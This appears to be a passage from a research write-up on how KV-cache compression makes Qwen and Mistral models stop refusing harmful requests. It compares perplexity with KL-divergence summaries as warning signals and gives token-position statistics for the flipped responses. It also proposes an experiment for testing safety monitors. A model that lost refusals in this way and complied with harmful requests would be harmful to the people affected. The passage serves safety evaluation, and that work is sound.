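Mean KL divergence might have detected the lost refusals that perplexity missed in the Mistral result. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the text, so increases and decreases can cancel, as Dutta and colleagues point out. Suppose a text has two positions with two possible tokens each, and the probability of the correct token goes from 0.50 to 0.25 at one and from 0.25 to 0.50 at the other. Perplexity stays at 2.83. The KL divergences are 0.144 and 0.131 nats, and they cannot cancel because KL divergence is never negative.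 Mean KL could still have missed the lost refusals if it was measured on the same Wikipedia text, because that text contains no harmful requests.

### Where flipped responses first differ

Xu and colleagues also recorded the first token where each flipped response differed from the original model's refusal. Their figures are for a 4-bit cache.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that became compliance | 465 | 50 |
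| First difference at token 1 | 100% | 8% |
| First difference at tokens 2 to 10 | 0% | 74% |
| First difference at token 11 or later | 0% | 18% |
| Median position | 1 | 6 |
| Latest position | 1 | 31 |

Checking the most likely first token would have caught all of Qwen's flips but only 4 of Mistral's 50. For Mistral, 41 of the first differences fall within the first 10 tokens, and all of them fall within the first 31. Thirty-one tokens is still a small part of a long response, so a summary of only the opening would dilute these differences much less than a mean over the whole text.

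Xu and colleagues link the contrast between Qwen and Mistral to where in each network refusal is vulnerable. Compressing only Qwen's first layer to 3 bits turned 68.8 percent of its refusals into compliance on a smaller set of prompts. In Mistral, 12 of the 32 layers each had an effect above 10 percent. But a 4-bit cache also raised Qwen's perplexity from 6.5 to about 45,000, which means its predictions had collapsed on ordinary text too. A difference at the first token is therefore not surprising.

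The first token where two responses differ also may not be the decisive one. They may first differ in a harmless choice of words, then differ in whether they refuse several tokens later. Only the first section's test for decisive tokens could determine whether the first difference caused the flip. The positions are also known only for flipped responses. If responses that remained refusals first differ just as early, the position would be weak evidence about the cause of a flip.

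### The missing test for safety

No study appears to have tested several summaries of KL divergence against refusals or any other safety outcome. Nikolić and colleagues compared the summaries using capability benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues compared refusals with perplexity. Any claim that the 99th percentile or the maximum is the best warning of lost refusals is therefore inferred from how the change is distributed across tokens.

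The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would identify flips by comparing the two models' responses to harmful requests, and measure per-token divergences by teacher forcing on the original model's responses. They could then compute the mean, median, percentiles, maximum and sum of the divergences, over the whole response and over its first few tokens. The changed models should include fine-tuned and steered ones as well as compressed ones, because compression alone seems to move most of the summaries together.

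The experiment would have to count flips from refusal to compliance separately from flips in the other direction, because the refusal rate alone can hide them, as it did for Mistral. It would also need harmless requests, since a model such as LLaMA with a 3-bit cache can keep refusing harmful requests and still become much worse at telling them apart from harmless ones.
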